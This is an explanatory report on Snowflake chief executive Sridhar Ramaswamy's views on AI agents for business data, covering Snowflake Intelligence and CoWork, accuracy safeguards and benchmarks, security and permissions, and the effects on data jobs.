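# Sridhar Ramaswamy on AI agents and the automation of enterprise data work

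## Ramaswamy, Snowflake and the launch of Snowflake Intelligence

Sridhar Ramaswamy is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Snowflake, an American company whose software stores and analyses other companies' data. Since taking the job in February 2024, he has argued that AI agents will let any employee ask questions of their company's data in ordinary language and act on the answers. An AI agent here is a system in which a language model plans a task, calls tools or data sources, and uses the results to choose its next step. Snowflake sells an agent for office workers, which launched as Snowflake Intelligence and was renamed Snowflake CoWork in June 2026.

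### From databases to search and back

Ramaswamy earned a doctorate in databases at Brown University and then spent a few years in the database research group at Bell Labs. He described his career in Stratechery's *An Interview with Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy About Data and AI* (2025). He had been running a software group at a startup before he joined Google in 2003, where he chose to work as an engineer again, with no staff. By his account, he joined the team that served advertisements beside search results by accident. The team's systems had to match every advertisement shown to every user with the record of clicks, and do it on time. He eventually ran all of Google's advertising products. Snowflake (2024), announcing his appointment, called him an integral part of that business's growth from $1.5 billion to over $100 billion during his 15 years there.

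In 2019 Ramaswamy co-founded Neeva, an ad-free subscription search engine. Early in 2023 Neeva launched a version that retrieved relevant web pages and then had a language model write an answer citing them. The citations were a defence against hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported by the data. Ramaswamy told Stratechery that Neeva had picked the right problem two or three years too early. CRN's *Snowflake Acquires Neeva, Brings Generative AI Search Capabilities To Its Data Cloud* reported that the company said on 20 May 2023 it would shut the search engine down. Four days later Snowflake (2023) announced that it was buying Neeva to bring conversational search to business data.

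Ramaswamy originally agreed to stay six months and set a plan for AI. He became senior vice president of AI and led the launch of Cortex, the company's set of AI services. On 28 February 2024 he succeeded Frank Slootman, who retired as chief executive and stayed on as chairman. According to CIO Dive, Slootman told investors the same day that generative AI called for "a hard-driving technologist".

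### What Snowflake holds, and who can ask it questions

Snowflake began as a cloud data warehouse, a central store on rented servers where a company gathers records from its separate systems to analyse them together. Older warehouses were machines with fixed storage and computing power, so when one department ran a heavy analysis, others had to wait. Snowflake's founders separated storage from computing power, which lets a customer put more processors on a job without buying more storage and lets two teams work on the same data at once.

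The second part of Snowflake's business is data sharing, which lets one company give another live access to a data set. Companies used to send each other files overnight, and Ramaswamy notes that banks still do. He says the investment firm Fidelity requires its partners to deliver data through Snowflake. In *From data breach scandal to AI darling*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview from spring 2025, he added that large public companies close their monthly books on the platform.

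Most of this data is stored in tables, and SQL is the standard language for querying them. Few sales managers or buyers write SQL, so a manager who wants to know why renewals fell in one region asks an analyst. The analyst works out which tables hold the figures and what the company counts as a renewal, writes the query, and sends back a number. If the question is likely to recur, the analyst may build a dashboard, a page of charts in a program such as Tableau or Power BI. Either way, the manager has to wait, and any follow-up question means a further delay.

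Ramaswamy objects to dashboards partly because they are flat pages, and a data set with ten or twelve dimensions (such as region, product, customer type and month) has far more possible views than a page can show. He wants people to ask for the view they need and then ask a follow-up. He concedes that answers from AI will not be as sophisticated as a dashboard that someone spent six months building.

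### The bank's report for Bob

Software often labelled "talk to your data" shortens that wait by turning an ordinary question into a database query and returning the answer. An agent is meant to do more, but Ramaswamy said on Masters of Scale that the term "agentic AI" is "vastly misused". He said friends who run search companies tell him they are powering agentic AI, when they actually make a search index that a chatbot can look things up in.

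His own definition is that agentic AI strings different systems together to do something larger than any of them can do alone. His example is a bank that wants to send a customer, Bob, a report on the shares he owns. The work goes like this:

1. The language model receives the request and drafts a plan. Ramaswamy thinks models are very good at this part.
2. Following the plan, the agent queries the bank's own table of holdings and gets the list of companies whose shares Bob owns.
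3. It uses that list to fetch further data on each company, and combines the two.
4. It searches a news source for stories about the same companies from the past three days.
5. It decides which stories are important enough to show Bob. Someone has to define "important enough", and he says that takes a little coding.
6. It writes the report, with the state of the portfolio, the movements in the figures Bob cares about, and ten articles he may want to read.

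The search index that his friends sell could serve step 4. The system is an agent because each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so it cannot look up the companies until it has read Bob's holdings. As a result, if step 2 returns the wrong list, the market data, the news and the report will all be about the wrong companies, however well the model writes. Step 5 is a different kind of task because there is no single correct set of ten articles.

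Ramaswamy called this "a very simple agentic system". It is also cautiously designed, since it reads from several places and produces a document but does not sell shares or change records at the bank. He said he wanted an agent that would deal with two airlines' websites and work out which flight he should take, but counted this among the "pretty hard problems" still to come.

### From announcement to CoWork

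Snowflake promised both kinds of work, answering and acting, from the start, but delivered them about a year apart. The company calls a feature a private preview when only selected customers can try it, a public preview when any customer can try it but it is unfinished, and generally available when it is ready for ordinary use.

On 12 November 2024, Snowflake announced that Snowflake Intelligence would be "in private preview soon", so customers could not use it yet. Snowflake planned to let employees ask questions about tables and documents together, including material from Slack, Salesforce and SharePoint. Agents would then call other programs or write to Snowflake tables to record a business decision. Two components already existed. Cortex Search, which finds and cites passages in documents, was generally available, and Cortex Analyst, which answers questions from tables by writing SQL,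 was in public preview.

Seven months later, at its annual conference in San Francisco, Snowflake (2025) presented the product again in more detail and said a public preview would come "soon". Models from Anthropic and OpenAI would run inside Snowflake's own systems, and the agent would draw charts. It would also apply the customer's existing access rules, so an employee could not use it to read a colleague's salary. Snowflake described action in softer terms than before, saying agents would "assist users in taking action". The preview opened on 1 August 2025, and Snowflake's note on it (2025) lists the agents' outputs as answers, insights and charts.

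Snowflake Intelligence became generally available on 4 November 2025. In its press release that day, Snowflake (2025) spoke of taking action from data, but the functions in the accompanying release note (Snowflake, 2025) are again for answering questions, with instant answers, charts, and analysis across tables and documents. On the same day the company released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents connect to business software and databases. Snowflake (2025) said the server let agents retrieve data from a customer's Snowflake account, and the press release listed Anthropic's and Salesforce's agents among the outside agents it was meant for. The server did not give Snowflake's own agent a way to change anything in Salesforce.

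In a post of 21 April, Snowflake (2026) renamed the product's category "personal work agent" and described "a shift from read-only insights to real action". The earlier version had lacked the ability to take action. In the post's main example, a sales leader preparing a weekly forecast asks which deals are likely to slip, has the agent draft emails to the five customers most at risk, and tells it to post a summary to the sales team's Slack channel. Only the last request changes something in another system, and Snowflake marked that capability "generally available soon".

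The new name arrived at the next conference, which opened on 1 June 2026, as Hwang (2026) reported for the Korean outlet DigitalToday. Snowflake explains on its product page that the old name no longer fitted a product that had grown beyond "conversational analytics". By then the outward connections had lost their "soon". Snowflake's launch post for CoWork (2026) says that the agent can draft emails in Gmail, update tickets in the project-tracking program Jira, post to Slack and log activity in Salesforce. Much of the rest of that post is in the future tense, and the research firm Forrester, in Forrester's *Snowflake Summit 2026* (2026), warned buyers that their difficulty would be separating vision from execution. Over the following months Snowflake delivered a good part of the list:

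- Artifacts are saved charts and tables that refresh with new data and show each colleague only what that colleague may see. They became generally available on 17 June, according to Snowflake's release note (2026).
- Deep Research breaks an open question ("why did margins fall?") into several smaller investigations, runs them at the same time, and combines the findings in a report that traces each claim to its source. Snowflake (2026) made it generally available on 7 July, and from 30 October, as Snowflake's list of updates (2026) records, it could search the web as well.
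- The iPhone app left preview on 13 July, and Snowflake's note on the app (2026) lists chat, voice input and citations among its functions.
- Automations repeat a question on a schedule. Snowflake (2026) opened a public preview on 6 August, in which each run uses fresh data and the employee gets a summary by email with a link to the full report.
- Skills are multi-step routines that an employee saves and reruns. In April Snowflake had said Skills would be generally available "soon". In June it promised a public preview of the kind that users make for themselves, and Snowflake (2026) opened that preview on 18 August.

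Automations do less than Snowflake described in June, when it said an agent would work in the background, watch for particular conditions and anomalies, and send alerts by email, Slack or phone. According to Snowflake's documentation, the preview could only email reports on a fixed schedule, at most once an hour. The product page in December 2026 still describes a schedule that the user sets. Automations can therefore compare accounts every Monday, but they don't watch for problems between scheduled runs.

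Other promised features had not progressed. Cortex Sense, for example, was due in private preview "soon" in June, and the product page still listed it that way in December. It is meant to learn a company's own definitions, such as what it counts as revenue, from past queries and dashboards. This would spare data teams much of the work of writing a semantic model, a description for the AI of what a company's tables, columns and measures mean.

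Agents can also act in other systems after some setup, which Snowflake's *MCP Connectors* describes. An administrator obtains credentials from the other provider, such as Salesforce, and registers its server with Snowflake. A developer adds that server to an agent, and each employee then signs in to the outside service. When an employee makes a request, the agent fetches the list of tools the server offers, picks one by its description, and sends it the details to create a Jira ticket, for example, or change a customer record. Snowflake logs the call but does not vouch for external servers, and it disclaims responsibility for errors, data loss or security incidents that come from using them. A company can discard a mistaken report, but it has to find and repair a mistaken change to a customer record itself.

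### Three positions and a commercial interest

Ramaswamy argues that a model's raw output is not reliable enough for company decisions, so an agent must cite its sources, rely on examples that human analysts have checked, and decline questions it should not answer. He also argues that agents will make data work more productive by letting many more employees get answers without waiting for an analyst, and by doing the easier parts of technical jobs while people handle the hard cases. He expects use to be broad but shallow at first, and to deepen as companies learn to tell what is real from hype.

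Ramaswamy has a commercial interest in the agents he describes. Snowflake earns money when customers use computing power on its platform, as he told Fortune's Goldman (2024) in *With $30 billion in lost market value and big shoes to fill*. An employee's question uses that computing power when it makes the agent query a table, and Snowflake also bills the customer for every run of an Automation. A company where thousands of people ask questions is therefore a better customer than one where a few dozen analysts do. On 2 December 2026, presenting quarterly results, he said that CoWork "opens up big new opportunities to directly engage with business users", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Snowflake CEO Ramaswamy explains CoWork and the AI flywheel bet* (2026). Product revenue had grown 45%, as Estrada (2026) reported the next day in *Snowflake names new CFO while boosting forecast on 45% product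 revenue growth*.

His warnings about raw models also serve Snowflake's business. The company stopped developing large general-purpose models because it was too expensive, and it now offers other companies' models alongside its own data tools. If a model alone were enough, customers would have less reason to pay for the search, checking and access controls that Snowflake adds. He has also said that when capable models become cheap, the data in Snowflake becomes more valuable and the model companies become less valuable.

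## Whether agents can be trusted with company data, and where people must check them

In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview *Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy on Using Data to Create Simple, Reliable AI*, Ramaswamy said he tells customers that they have "no business believing the raw output of a language model". A model alone, he said, cannot tell truth from falsehood, or an authoritative source from one that isn't. That April, in *Hallucinations are the bane of AI-driven insights*, Ramaswamy (2024) had advised developers to treat a model as an "interlocutor" that interprets the question and phrases the answer, and to get the facts from somewhere else.

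The accuracy he expects depends on the use. He wrote that a program for choosing advertisements is still worth having if it is mostly right, but that there is no margin for error when a customer asks how much this month's invoice is.

### Why company tables defeat a general model

A model can write flawless SQL and still query the wrong table. Ramaswamy told Sequoia that some of Snowflake's customers have 200,000 tables, and that the word "revenue" probably appears in several tens of thousands of them with different meanings. One table might count a sale when the customer signs, and another when the money arrives. Some column names mean the opposite of what they appear to mean. He said the chance that even the best model would understand such a database unaided was "close to zero". Snowflake's post on how Cortex Analyst works (2024) compares the model to a very clever analyst who has just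 joined the company.

The resulting mistakes are hard to spot. Snowflake (2024) gives an example from its own tests, a question about the daily change in the cost of goods sold during one week. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a query that compared each row with the previous one. If the table has no row for Sunday, that query compares Monday with Saturday, and the result appears as a one-day change. The query runs without an error and the number looks plausible.

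### What Snowflake puts around the model

Ramaswamy's remedy is to give the model a smaller job and test the whole system the way engineers test other software. At first, Cortex Analyst worked only on a single view in which a data team had already combined the relevant tables. Snowflake explained that combining tables can make a query count some items twice or miss others, and that AI models handled this badly.

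The data team then writes a semantic model, which can define "North America" as the United States, Canada and Mexico so that every query about the region uses those three countries. The model can also hide all but one of a company's versions of "sales".

When an employee asks a question, Cortex Analyst first decides whether to answer it, then works out how. Ramaswamy regards these as separate problems that different models can handle. If someone asks for last year's best product and the semantic model contains several measures of "best", Cortex Analyst rejects the question and suggests similar ones it can answer. Ramaswamy told Stratechery that one of the first things people ask a chatbot is what their revenue will be in 15 years. Analysts therefore store both queries they have verified and questions the system should refuse.

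For a question that passes, Cortex Analyst retrieves verified queries that resemble it. It also looks up the wording stored in the database, because a search for "USA" finds nothing in a column that contains "United States of America". Several language models each write a query against a simplified version of the tables, and the system translates these into queries on the real tables. A compiler checks whether each query is valid, which catches invented columns and functions, and a model retries any query that fails. A final model uses the candidates to produce one query. The compiler would not catch the missing Sunday, because that query is valid SQL.

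Documents have a different safeguard, citations, which Ramaswamy's team had relied on at Neeva and Snowflake carried over to Cortex Search. He wants company software to rank sources by trustworthiness, as search engines do, so that it prefers a human resources database to a stray file. But while search engines answer nearly everything, he wants company software to say "I don't know" when it lacks a confident answer.

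The last part is regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed set of questions after each change to check that the answers are still right. Ramaswamy told Sequoia that developers forget this standard practice with AI, even though adding a full stop to a prompt can sharply change a model's behaviour. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst evaluations* describes a feature that lets customers run such tests themselves. It compares new results with the customer's verified queries and flags any that used to pass but now fail, though it can only test questions that someone has written down.

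### The cost of declining to answer

Engineers describe the choice between answering and declining with two measures. Precision is the share of the answers given that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that receive a right answer. In this invented example, employees put the same 100 answerable questions to two systems:

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision | Recall |
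|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 70 | 68 | 2 | 30 | 97% | 68% |

System B gives eight fewer wrong answers than System A, but also 22 fewer right ones. If declining to answer does no harm in itself, B is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than 2.75 times as much harm as a right answer does good (22 divided by 8). A wrong answer probably does that much harm in the monthly accounts, but probably not in a manager's first look at a sales trend. Ramaswamy wants developers to make this trade-off deliberately. He also points out that a system can reach perfect precision by answering nothing, though it would then be useless.

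Precision matters more when an agent uses one answer to find the next, as in the bank's report for Bob. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, all five succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all five succeed 95% of the time. For all five to succeed 90% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 98% of the time.

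Real agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Snowflake says its agent revises its plan as intermediate results arrive, which gives it a chance to recover from a visible failure. But it probably wouldn't notice a wrong list of Bob's shares that looked normal.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Ramaswamy told Sequoia in 2024 that GPT-4 alone answered about 45% of questions about company data correctly, while Snowflake was "well in the 90s" and racing towards 99%. In a June 2025 speech, reported in CRN's *Snowflake CEO Ramaswamy Predicts ‘Zero Chance’ AI Agent Era SIs Look The* (2025), he still claimed "90-plus percent accuracy" for AI chatbots built with Cortex.

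Snowflake published its test method in August 2024. Staff wrote 150 questions about subjects such as sales, marketing and finance, ranging from simple lists to trends over time. Cortex Analyst got more than 90% right and GPT-4o got 51%, slightly above the figure Ramaswamy gave for GPT-4. Snowflake also tested rival products. VentureBeat reported that dedicated tools, including one from Databricks, reached 79%, so Snowflake's lead over them was much smaller than its lead over GPT-4o alone.

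The test left out much of the difficulty that Ramaswamy describes. All the questions concerned a single view of data that someone had already combined, so no system had to find the right "revenue" among thousands of tables. GPT-4o had to guess at some company definitions. When asked to rank products by forecast accuracy, it measured the errors as percentages, while Cortex Analyst had a semantic model that specified absolute differences. GPT-4o's answer was reasonable but didn't match the imaginary company's definition. Part of the gap therefore came from information that only Cortex Analyst had, which supports Ramaswamy's case for writing definitions down.

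The scoring was lenient because a question can have more than one correct answer. If a manager asks whether the company sells twice as many toys as books, "yes" and the two sales figures are both correct. Human reviewers accepted several correct queries for a question, and a result could pass without matching every column. Snowflake said customers' own evaluations also came out at about 90% or higher, but gave no details.

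Snowflake scored lower on questions it had not written. Its paper *Agentic Semantic Model Improvement* reports a test on 392 questions from BIRD, a public text-to-SQL benchmark. Cortex Analyst averaged 78% across four databases, against 57% for the same Claude model without a semantic model. The 78% may be too high, because the software that refined the semantic models had access to BIRD's correct queries. However, some of BIRD's answers were wrong, and Snowflake counted every mismatch as an error by its system.

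### Independent tests and their faulty answer keys

Snowflake said in 2024 that it aimed to test Cortex Analyst on *Spider 2.0*, a harder public benchmark from XLANG Lab. The benchmark's databases come from real applications and often have more than 1,000 columns, and a correct answer can take more than 100 lines of SQL. On the 547-question version hosted by Snowflake, GPT-4o scored 13% with a basic agent. By May 2026, the top system, from the company Native, had reached 90%, and Arctic-FLEX, from Snowflake's research group, had scored 75%. The leaderboard had no entry for Cortex Analyst.

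Ramaswamy argues that reliability depends mostly on the engineering around the model, and these results partly support him. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the basic agent and 61% with a more elaborate one built by the Chinese company Meituan. But better models helped about as much. ReFoRCE, an agent that Hao AI Lab developed with Snowflake, scored 31% with OpenAI's o1-preview, the top score at the time, and 63% with o3, a later OpenAI model.

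BIRD scores have risen too. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported 80% for Google's specialised system, 73% for GPT-5.5 and 71% for Claude Opus 4.6. The BIRD leaderboard puts human performance at 93%. The AI company Thinking Machines reports in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* that it reached human-level accuracy by training a model on expert-verified examples, with no surrounding system. That result still relied heavily on human checking, which was done on the training data.

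These scores are less exact than they look, because many of the official answers are wrong. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had SQL experts review the answer keys with help from an AI agent. They found errors in 53% of a 498-question BIRD set, and in 63% of the 121 Spider 2.0 questions whose official queries were public in August 2025. These figures include questions that were merely ambiguous, and Spider's maintainers have since updated their queries. One official query swapped latitude and longitude, and another used a column that included kindergarten to answer a question about grades 1 to 12.

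Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD questions and rescored 16 agents to measure the effect of the errors. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, which means many of its correct answers had been marked wrong under the old key. Others fell, and the new rankings bore little relation to the original ones. Another team spent 15 days checking BIRD's full development set for *MCI-SQL* (2026) and corrected 412 of its 1,534 questions, or 27%. The two audits found different error rates, but at either rate, a lead of a few points on BIRD is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

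Even with a perfect answer key, these tests would not answer Ramaswamy's question. They give no credit for declining to answer, so the scores are closer to recall than to precision. They also supply much of the context that a company has to write itself, since BIRD includes hints with its questions and Spider 2.0 comes with documentation. The evidence against trusting a model alone to write SQL is much weaker than in 2024, but even a better model can't identify which of several definitions of revenue a company's finance department uses unless someone has recorded it.

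Two agents with accurate data can give incompatible answers to the same question if they don't share a set of definitions. Snowflake's Business Ontology lets a company approve one set for all its agents, but it was still in private preview in November (Dotson, 2026, *Snowflake expands agentic AI platform with business context and governance tools*).

### The dispute over hallucination rates

Ramaswamy complained on Masters of Scale in 2025 that the AI industry does not talk about hallucination rates, which makes it harder for business leaders to tell what is real from hype. Outsiders had already published some rates. Jones (2024), in Fortune, cited rates The New York Times had reported for popular models, including 3% for ChatGPT. Later that year, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 49% of Snowflake's questions. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task it was measured on. A wrong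 query also differs from an invented fact, because it can return a real number that answers a different question.

Snowflake's record on disclosure is mixed. Ramaswamy told Stratechery that "we have published metrics on Cortex Analyst", and the company has, with an unusually full account of the method. But the 2024 evaluation gives a single overall accuracy figure and does not separate wrong answers from refusals, so readers cannot calculate the precision and recall that he says developers should weigh. It also gives no error rate from customers' everyday use.

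Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already argued against too much caution. At a Salesforce conference in September 2023, he said that developers could make a model speak only when it was certain, but that it would then lose the magic people like. Ramaswamy's position is closer to Altman's than it first appears. He told Stratechery that he would tune a system for precision when a question has an exact numerical answer, and that for open-ended analysis he would choose a more powerful model that plans better but makes more mistakes. Altman was talking about a general assistant, however, and accuracy matters more for business documents such as invoices.

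### What people check, and when

Ramaswamy describes three jobs for people. Analysts vet the example queries before anyone relies on them. Engineers handle the difficult cases when a company moves an old database to Snowflake, while AI handles the easy ones. He told Stratechery that both Snowflake and a large bank were "terrified" of making a mistake during an 18-month migration of the bank's most important data. He told CRN that tools for testing migrated data are poor because nobody likes testing. Everyone who uses the answers should read them with what he calls "educated skepticism", which means looking at the sources and watching for bias.

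The third job is the hardest to do well with tables. A sales manager can open a cited contract and read the clause, but the same manager uses Cortex Analyst because they can't write SQL, so they probably can't check a query either. Snowflake partly addresses this by having Cortex Analyst restate the question in plain words. If a manager asks which region sold most on Christmas Day, the answer includes a note that the question was interpreted as referring to 2023, and the manager can correct it. Snowflake also tries to have Cortex Analyst show intermediate figures. In the daily-costs example, it displays both dates, so anyone who looks can see if a Sunday is missing.

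Snowflake says that verified queries bring analysts "into the loop". The analysts have usually finished their work before an employee asks a question, although "human in the loop" often suggests that a person reviews each result. This is reasonable for questions, since checking every answer by hand would bring back the wait that agents are meant to remove. It is weaker protection when an agent changes a customer's record, because the change may happen before anyone looks at it.

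Before an agent can act in an outside system, Snowflake requires an administrator to register the connection and the employee to sign in. In November 2026 Ramaswamy said that an agent acting for a business must know what the data means, which data to trust and "what it's allowed to do". The controls Snowflake announced that day include detection of agent abuse, a trace of what each agent did, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit the damage an agent can do. These controls restrict agents or record their work, but none of them has a person approve a particular change.

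### Inherited permissions and the 2024 thefts

Much therefore depends on permissions. Ramaswamy told CRN that Snowflake's agents inherit a customer's masking rules as well as its access rules. Masking rules hide part of a record, such as most digits of an account number. A company does not have to write separate rules for its agents, but it does have to make sure that its existing rules are right, because an agent can quickly find a file that an employee was never meant to see and would not have found alone.

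The rules also depend on the person signed in being the employee. In 2024 thieves reached Snowflake customers' data through the customers' own accounts, and Masters of Scale put the number of companies affected at 165. Ramaswamy said that studies with outside partners found no breach of Snowflake's own systems. For over a decade the company had offered multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but customers could leave it off. He called security a shared responsibility and declined to blame anyone.

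Snowflake then began looking for logins from unexpected places and disabling passwords that turned up for sale online. In June 2025 Ramaswamy said the company would require two-factor authentication for every account. Agents make this protection more important, because someone who steals an employee's login may also get an assistant that can find the data.

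## What agents do to productivity and jobs in data work

Ramaswamy describes the benefit of agents mostly as time saved. In 2024 he told Sequoia Capital that the drug company Bayer wanted its business staff to get data "right now", without needing an analyst or a dashboard tool, or waiting a week for every change. He has since made similar claims about building software, finding out why a figure changed, migrating old databases and briefing salespeople. Snowflake has published a test of how often its answers are right, but Ramaswamy's claims about time rest on his judgement and on what his teams and customers tell him.

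### Projects that shrink to hours

The biggest savings Ramaswamy described in 2024 were in work that used to need programmers. A team building a chatbot from parts to answer questions from 100,000 documents has to copy the documents into cloud storage, recreate the rules on who may read each one, build a searchable index, choose a model and write code that routes each question. Snowflake packages those parts together. Ramaswamy said that a risky engineering project then "turns into six hours of work for an analyst". He did not name a project that took six hours, or say whether that time includes the testing he tells customers to do.

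Snowflake's salespeople use an agent that gathers data on a customer's spending, partners' updates on the customer's projects, and transcripts of colleagues' meetings. Ramaswamy told CRN in 2025 that the agent made this information "much easier" to get, but he didn't say how much time it saved.

Anahita Tafvizi, Snowflake's chief data analytics officer, gave SiliconANGLE (2026) a more specific account of how one job had changed. SiliconANGLE's video arm was a paid media partner of Snowflake's conference. When a data pipeline (a chain of programs that delivers fresh data) broke at two in the morning, an on-call analyst used to find the fault and propose a repair, and a colleague approved it. Now an agent does the analyst's part, and the proposed repair waits in someone's inbox until morning. The analyst can sleep through the night, but the pipeline presumably stays broken until the reviewer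 approves the repair.

### Easter in Germany

The task Ramaswamy has explained most fully is finding out why a business figure changed. At Google he received a daily email showing how the company had done the day before. Every few weeks revenue fell somewhere, and an analyst would look for the cause and report that it was Easter in Germany and Ascension Day in Brazil. (He was probably combining several occasions, since Ascension Day falls 39 days after Easter.) He said it took about a decade to build events like these into a forecast.

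He thinks an agent can do much of the search because analysts follow a routine. They split the figure by ten or so dimensions, see where the fall is concentrated, and split again. With invented numbers, an agent might work like this:

1. It finds that yesterday's revenue was $94 million, against a forecast of $100 million.
2. It asks Cortex Analyst for revenue by country. Germany brought in $14 million instead of $20 million, and every other country matched its forecast.
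3. It splits the German figure by product, device and customer type. Every part is down by about 30%, so no single product or group of customers explains the fall.
4. It looks for something that would affect all German customers at once, and finds that yesterday was Easter Monday.

The first three steps use only the company's own tables, while the fourth takes a calendar and some judgement. A payment failure across Germany could produce the same pattern, so someone should check how far revenue fell last Easter before blaming Easter for the drop.

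Ramaswamy told Sequoia that Snowflake had built prototypes that could remove "60, 70 percent of the work" of diagnosing such problems. He did not say how many problems Snowflake had tested them on, how it had timed the analysts, or how often the prototypes found the right cause. If the figure is right, an analyst could investigate 2.5 to 3.3 times as many problems in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.4 and 1 ÷ 0.3). An employer might then keep fewer analysts, or investigate small dips it used to ignore.

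### Migrations and the firms that carry them out

A migration moves a company's data, and the programs that use it, from an old database to a new one. Ramaswamy told Stratechery in 2025 that some customers give Snowflake one old database to migrate as a trial and promise 50 more if Snowflake does the job well and quickly. Migrating one database can take three months, and at that rate, migrating 50 one after another would take more than 12 years.

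By 2026 he was claiming a far greater speed-up. DigitalToday quoted him as saying that CoCo, Snowflake's coding agent, could cut the time for a migration from six months to six days, making it about 30 times as fast. In the quotation, he doesn't give the size of the database or say whether the six days include checking that the new system behaves like the old one.

Faster migrations are a problem for system integrators, the services firms that install, connect and migrate software for other companies. In June 2025 Ramaswamy said the global integrators understood there was "zero chance" of things working the same way in five years. He told CRN that integrators build data flows between systems and sometimes screens on top, and that agents should make both much easier to create.

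He expected regional integrators to adapt faster than global ones, which sell long engagements with many people on site. He said a regional firm wants to finish a project in six weeks and, given a better tool, will be "just as happy" to finish in three. That probably depends on whether the firm charges by the project or by the day.

His five-year timeframe ends in June 2030. A year into it, he told CRN that solution providers were still "critical to our go-to market" and described a "gold rush" to see who could create value for companies fastest. So far he has predicted that these firms will work differently, but he has not said how many people they will employ.

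### From tasks to job titles

In 2024 and 2025, Ramaswamy said little about job losses, and his interviews dealt mainly with tasks, delays and products. He came closest to the subject when Stratechery asked whether Snowflake would need a larger services organisation to carry out migrations. He replied that he didn't think it was "a matter of people", and that the answer was much better technology. He also conceded that early AI answers would be shallower than a carefully built dashboard, which suggests that experienced analysts would keep the harder work for a while.

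Ramaswamy was blunter in April 2026, when he predicted on a TechCrunch podcast that software engineers still deciding whether to use AI would soon be unemployed. The podcast is summarised in *Snowflake's transition from storing data to shipping with it* (2026). He considered writing small pieces of code from documentation "largely automatable", but said that designing a large system still took taste. Snowflake was hiring salespeople, engineers who had started their careers with AI, and people to teach outside developers.

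In June, Ramaswamy told Fortune that the belief in current job descriptions was "a complete myth" (Brady, 2026, *Snowflake CEO says there's a big myth at the heart of every org chart*). He said that many jobs were "simply not needed" and that new ones would be needed. He added that everyone understands this until it comes to their own team. He thought good young hires had a profound advantage because they "have no good old days". In Brady's account, he did not name the jobs that would go or the ones that would replace them.

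### Snowflake's own cuts

Snowflake had already cut about 70 people in March 2026, mainly from the team that wrote its technical documentation, DigitalToday reported, citing Business Insider. The company confirmed the cuts and said they were meant to align teams with its long-term strategy, according to Briefly's *Snowflake makes cuts as part of 'targeted adjustments' to the company's strategy*.

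Ramaswamy connected them to AI on the April podcast. According to the summary, agents now generate the documentation, and some of the writers moved to building the tools for it. This is a fairly clear case of agents taking over a task from people, and it happened to writers before it happened to data analysts.

Snowflake's chief information officer, Mike Blandina, gave a different reason for cutting engineers. He told The Information in June 2026 that he had used layoffs as a "provocative way" to get his staff to use AI tools, and that "my team hated me" at the time. According to The State of AI's *Snowflake CIO Says He Used Layoffs to Force Engineers onto AI Tools* (2026), which retells that report, Blandina had received a headcount target for the end of 2026 and cut to it on 15 January instead of gradually over the year. He then told the remaining engineers that they would all fail if they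 developed software the old way, because there were no longer enough of them. Snowflake laid off 200 people across the company, or about 2% of its staff, in the three months to 31 January.

Blandina called this "proving the concept," meaning that the company would find out whether the productivity was real by working with fewer people. This is a poor test because a smaller team can keep up by dropping projects or working longer hours, and he described no similar team that kept its staff for comparison. He also cut the engineers before he knew whether the tools could make up for them, so the layoffs are not evidence that AI had already replaced their work.

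He also used gentler methods. In SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding moves from weekend hobby to enterprise change management mandate* (2026), he described shortening his team's work cycle from three weeks to one and measuring engineers' use of the tools. He also spent five Sundays building a working system with AI, then demonstrated it beside his team's effort. He told The Information that older, senior engineers had hesitated more than younger ones, which fits Ramaswamy's view of young hires.

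AI saves engineers time but costs money to run. According to The State of AI, Snowflake is worried about its growing AI bill and has switched to cheaper models for certain tasks.

### What Snowflake's job survey counted

*The ROI of Gen AI and Agents* (Snowflake, 2026), a survey published in March 2026, reported more positive results. It found that 77% of organisations had seen AI create jobs, while 46% had seen it eliminate them. Snowflake and the research firm Omdia surveyed 2,050 business and technology leaders in ten countries between 13 August and 17 September 2025, all of whom influenced their organisation's AI purchases.

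Of the respondents, 42% said AI had only created jobs, 11% said it had only eliminated them, and 35% said it had done both. In total, 77% reported that AI had created jobs and 46% that it had eliminated them. Of those who reported both, 69% called the overall effect positive.

Snowflake concluded that AI was driving "overall job growth", but the survey counted organisations rather than the jobs each one gained or lost. Among 100 organisations that answered exactly as the sample did, 42 would have only created jobs, 11 would have only eliminated them, and 35 would have done both. If the 42 added five jobs each, the 11 lost 50 each, and gains and losses cancelled out in the 35, the 100 organisations would have 340 fewer jobs in total (210 gained and 550 lost), even though 77% of them reported job creation. With other numbers, the total could rise. Calculating the real total would require knowing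 how many jobs each organisation gained and lost.

Snowflake also found that 75% of organisations using AI in many ways reported a positive effect on jobs, compared with 56% of those at an early stage. It took this as a sign that more AI leads to more employment. But a fast-growing company may both hire more people and buy more AI, which would produce the same pattern. People who choose AI products also have a reason to think well of the results.

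The results for data work were less encouraging. Respondents reported job losses most often in IT operations (40%), followed by data analytics and customer service (37% each). IT operations also led in job gains, at 56%, but Snowflake's announcement doesn't include a figure for gains in data analytics. The survey closed about seven weeks before Snowflake Intelligence became generally available, so it can't show how that product affected analysts' jobs.

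### Young workers and borrowed explanations

American payroll records give a less hopeful picture of young workers than Ramaswamy does. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used data from the payroll company ADP to track employment after generative AI came into wide use. After allowing for firm-wide changes, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to people of that age in less exposed work. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

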